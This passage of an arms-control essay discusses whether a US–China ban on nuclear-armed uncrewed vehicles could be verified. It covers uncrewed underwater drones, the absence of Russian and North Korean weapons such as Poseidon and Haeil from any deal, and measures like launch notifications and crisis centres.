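Ordinary drones could also offer a way around the ban. China's large uncrewed underwater vehicles might carry sensors, mines or torpedoes, all of which the ban would allow. If a hull also had room for a nuclear warhead, either country could build a fleet legally and arm it in a crisis. Inspectors could check for warheads only in port, because they would need to look inside the hull or hold radiation detectors very close to it. A few metres of water absorb most of the radiation from a warhead.

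China seems unlikely to allow inspections. It refuses even to discuss the growth of its arsenal with the United States, according to Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026). So a ban between the two countries would probably have to begin with unverified promises from both.

Such promises are easier to get when they require little change. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* makes this point about a joint statement on human control, which would have required nothing new of the United States because it had already made the promise alone. China's position has also changed. In September 2024 GZERO Media reported that, according to the White House, China had refused to commit itself on human control, but two months later Xi affirmed the principle with Biden. A ban on uncrewed platforms would require somewhat more of the United States, which would have to rule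 out sending the B-21 on nuclear missions without a crew.

Russia's absence is a harder problem. Russia has tested both Poseidon and Burevestnik, and a US–China agreement would leave it free to deploy them. North Korea would also be free to continue work on Haeil, an underwater drone that it says can carry a nuclear warhead. It announced tests of the drone in 2023 and 2024. The ban might still stop China from following Russia's example, and it would leave Russia more isolated if Russia deployed the weapons. But American officials could reasonably object to accepting a limit that the main offender ignores.

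Smaller measures could include Russia from the start. The European Council on Foreign Relations thinks the three countries could agree to notify one another before missile launches, and that China could set up a round-the-clock crisis centre like those in the United States and Russia. The notifications could also cover Poseidon and Burevestnik tests, and the centres could report that a vehicle was missing or that its owner had sent a recall. Neither measure would require inspections or a definition of autonomy. The other side might not believe the message, but it would hear about the lost weapon from the owner before its own navy found it.
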